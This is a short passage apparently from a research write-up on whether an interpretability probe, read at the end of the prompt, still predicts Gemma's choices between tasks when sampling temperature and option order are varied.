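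This probably matters little for Zhou and Ackerman's comparison, because outcomes in the top and bottom thirds of a ranking are usually far apart. It could matter more for options that a model values almost equally. Gemma would be a good model to test this on, because anyone can download its weights and set its temperature. An experimenter could have it repeat the choices between tasks at several temperatures, in both orders, and check whether the probe still predicts them. The probe's readings are taken at the end of the prompt, before any token is sampled, so they would be the same at every temperature. Any change in how well they matched the choices would therefore have to come from the sampling.
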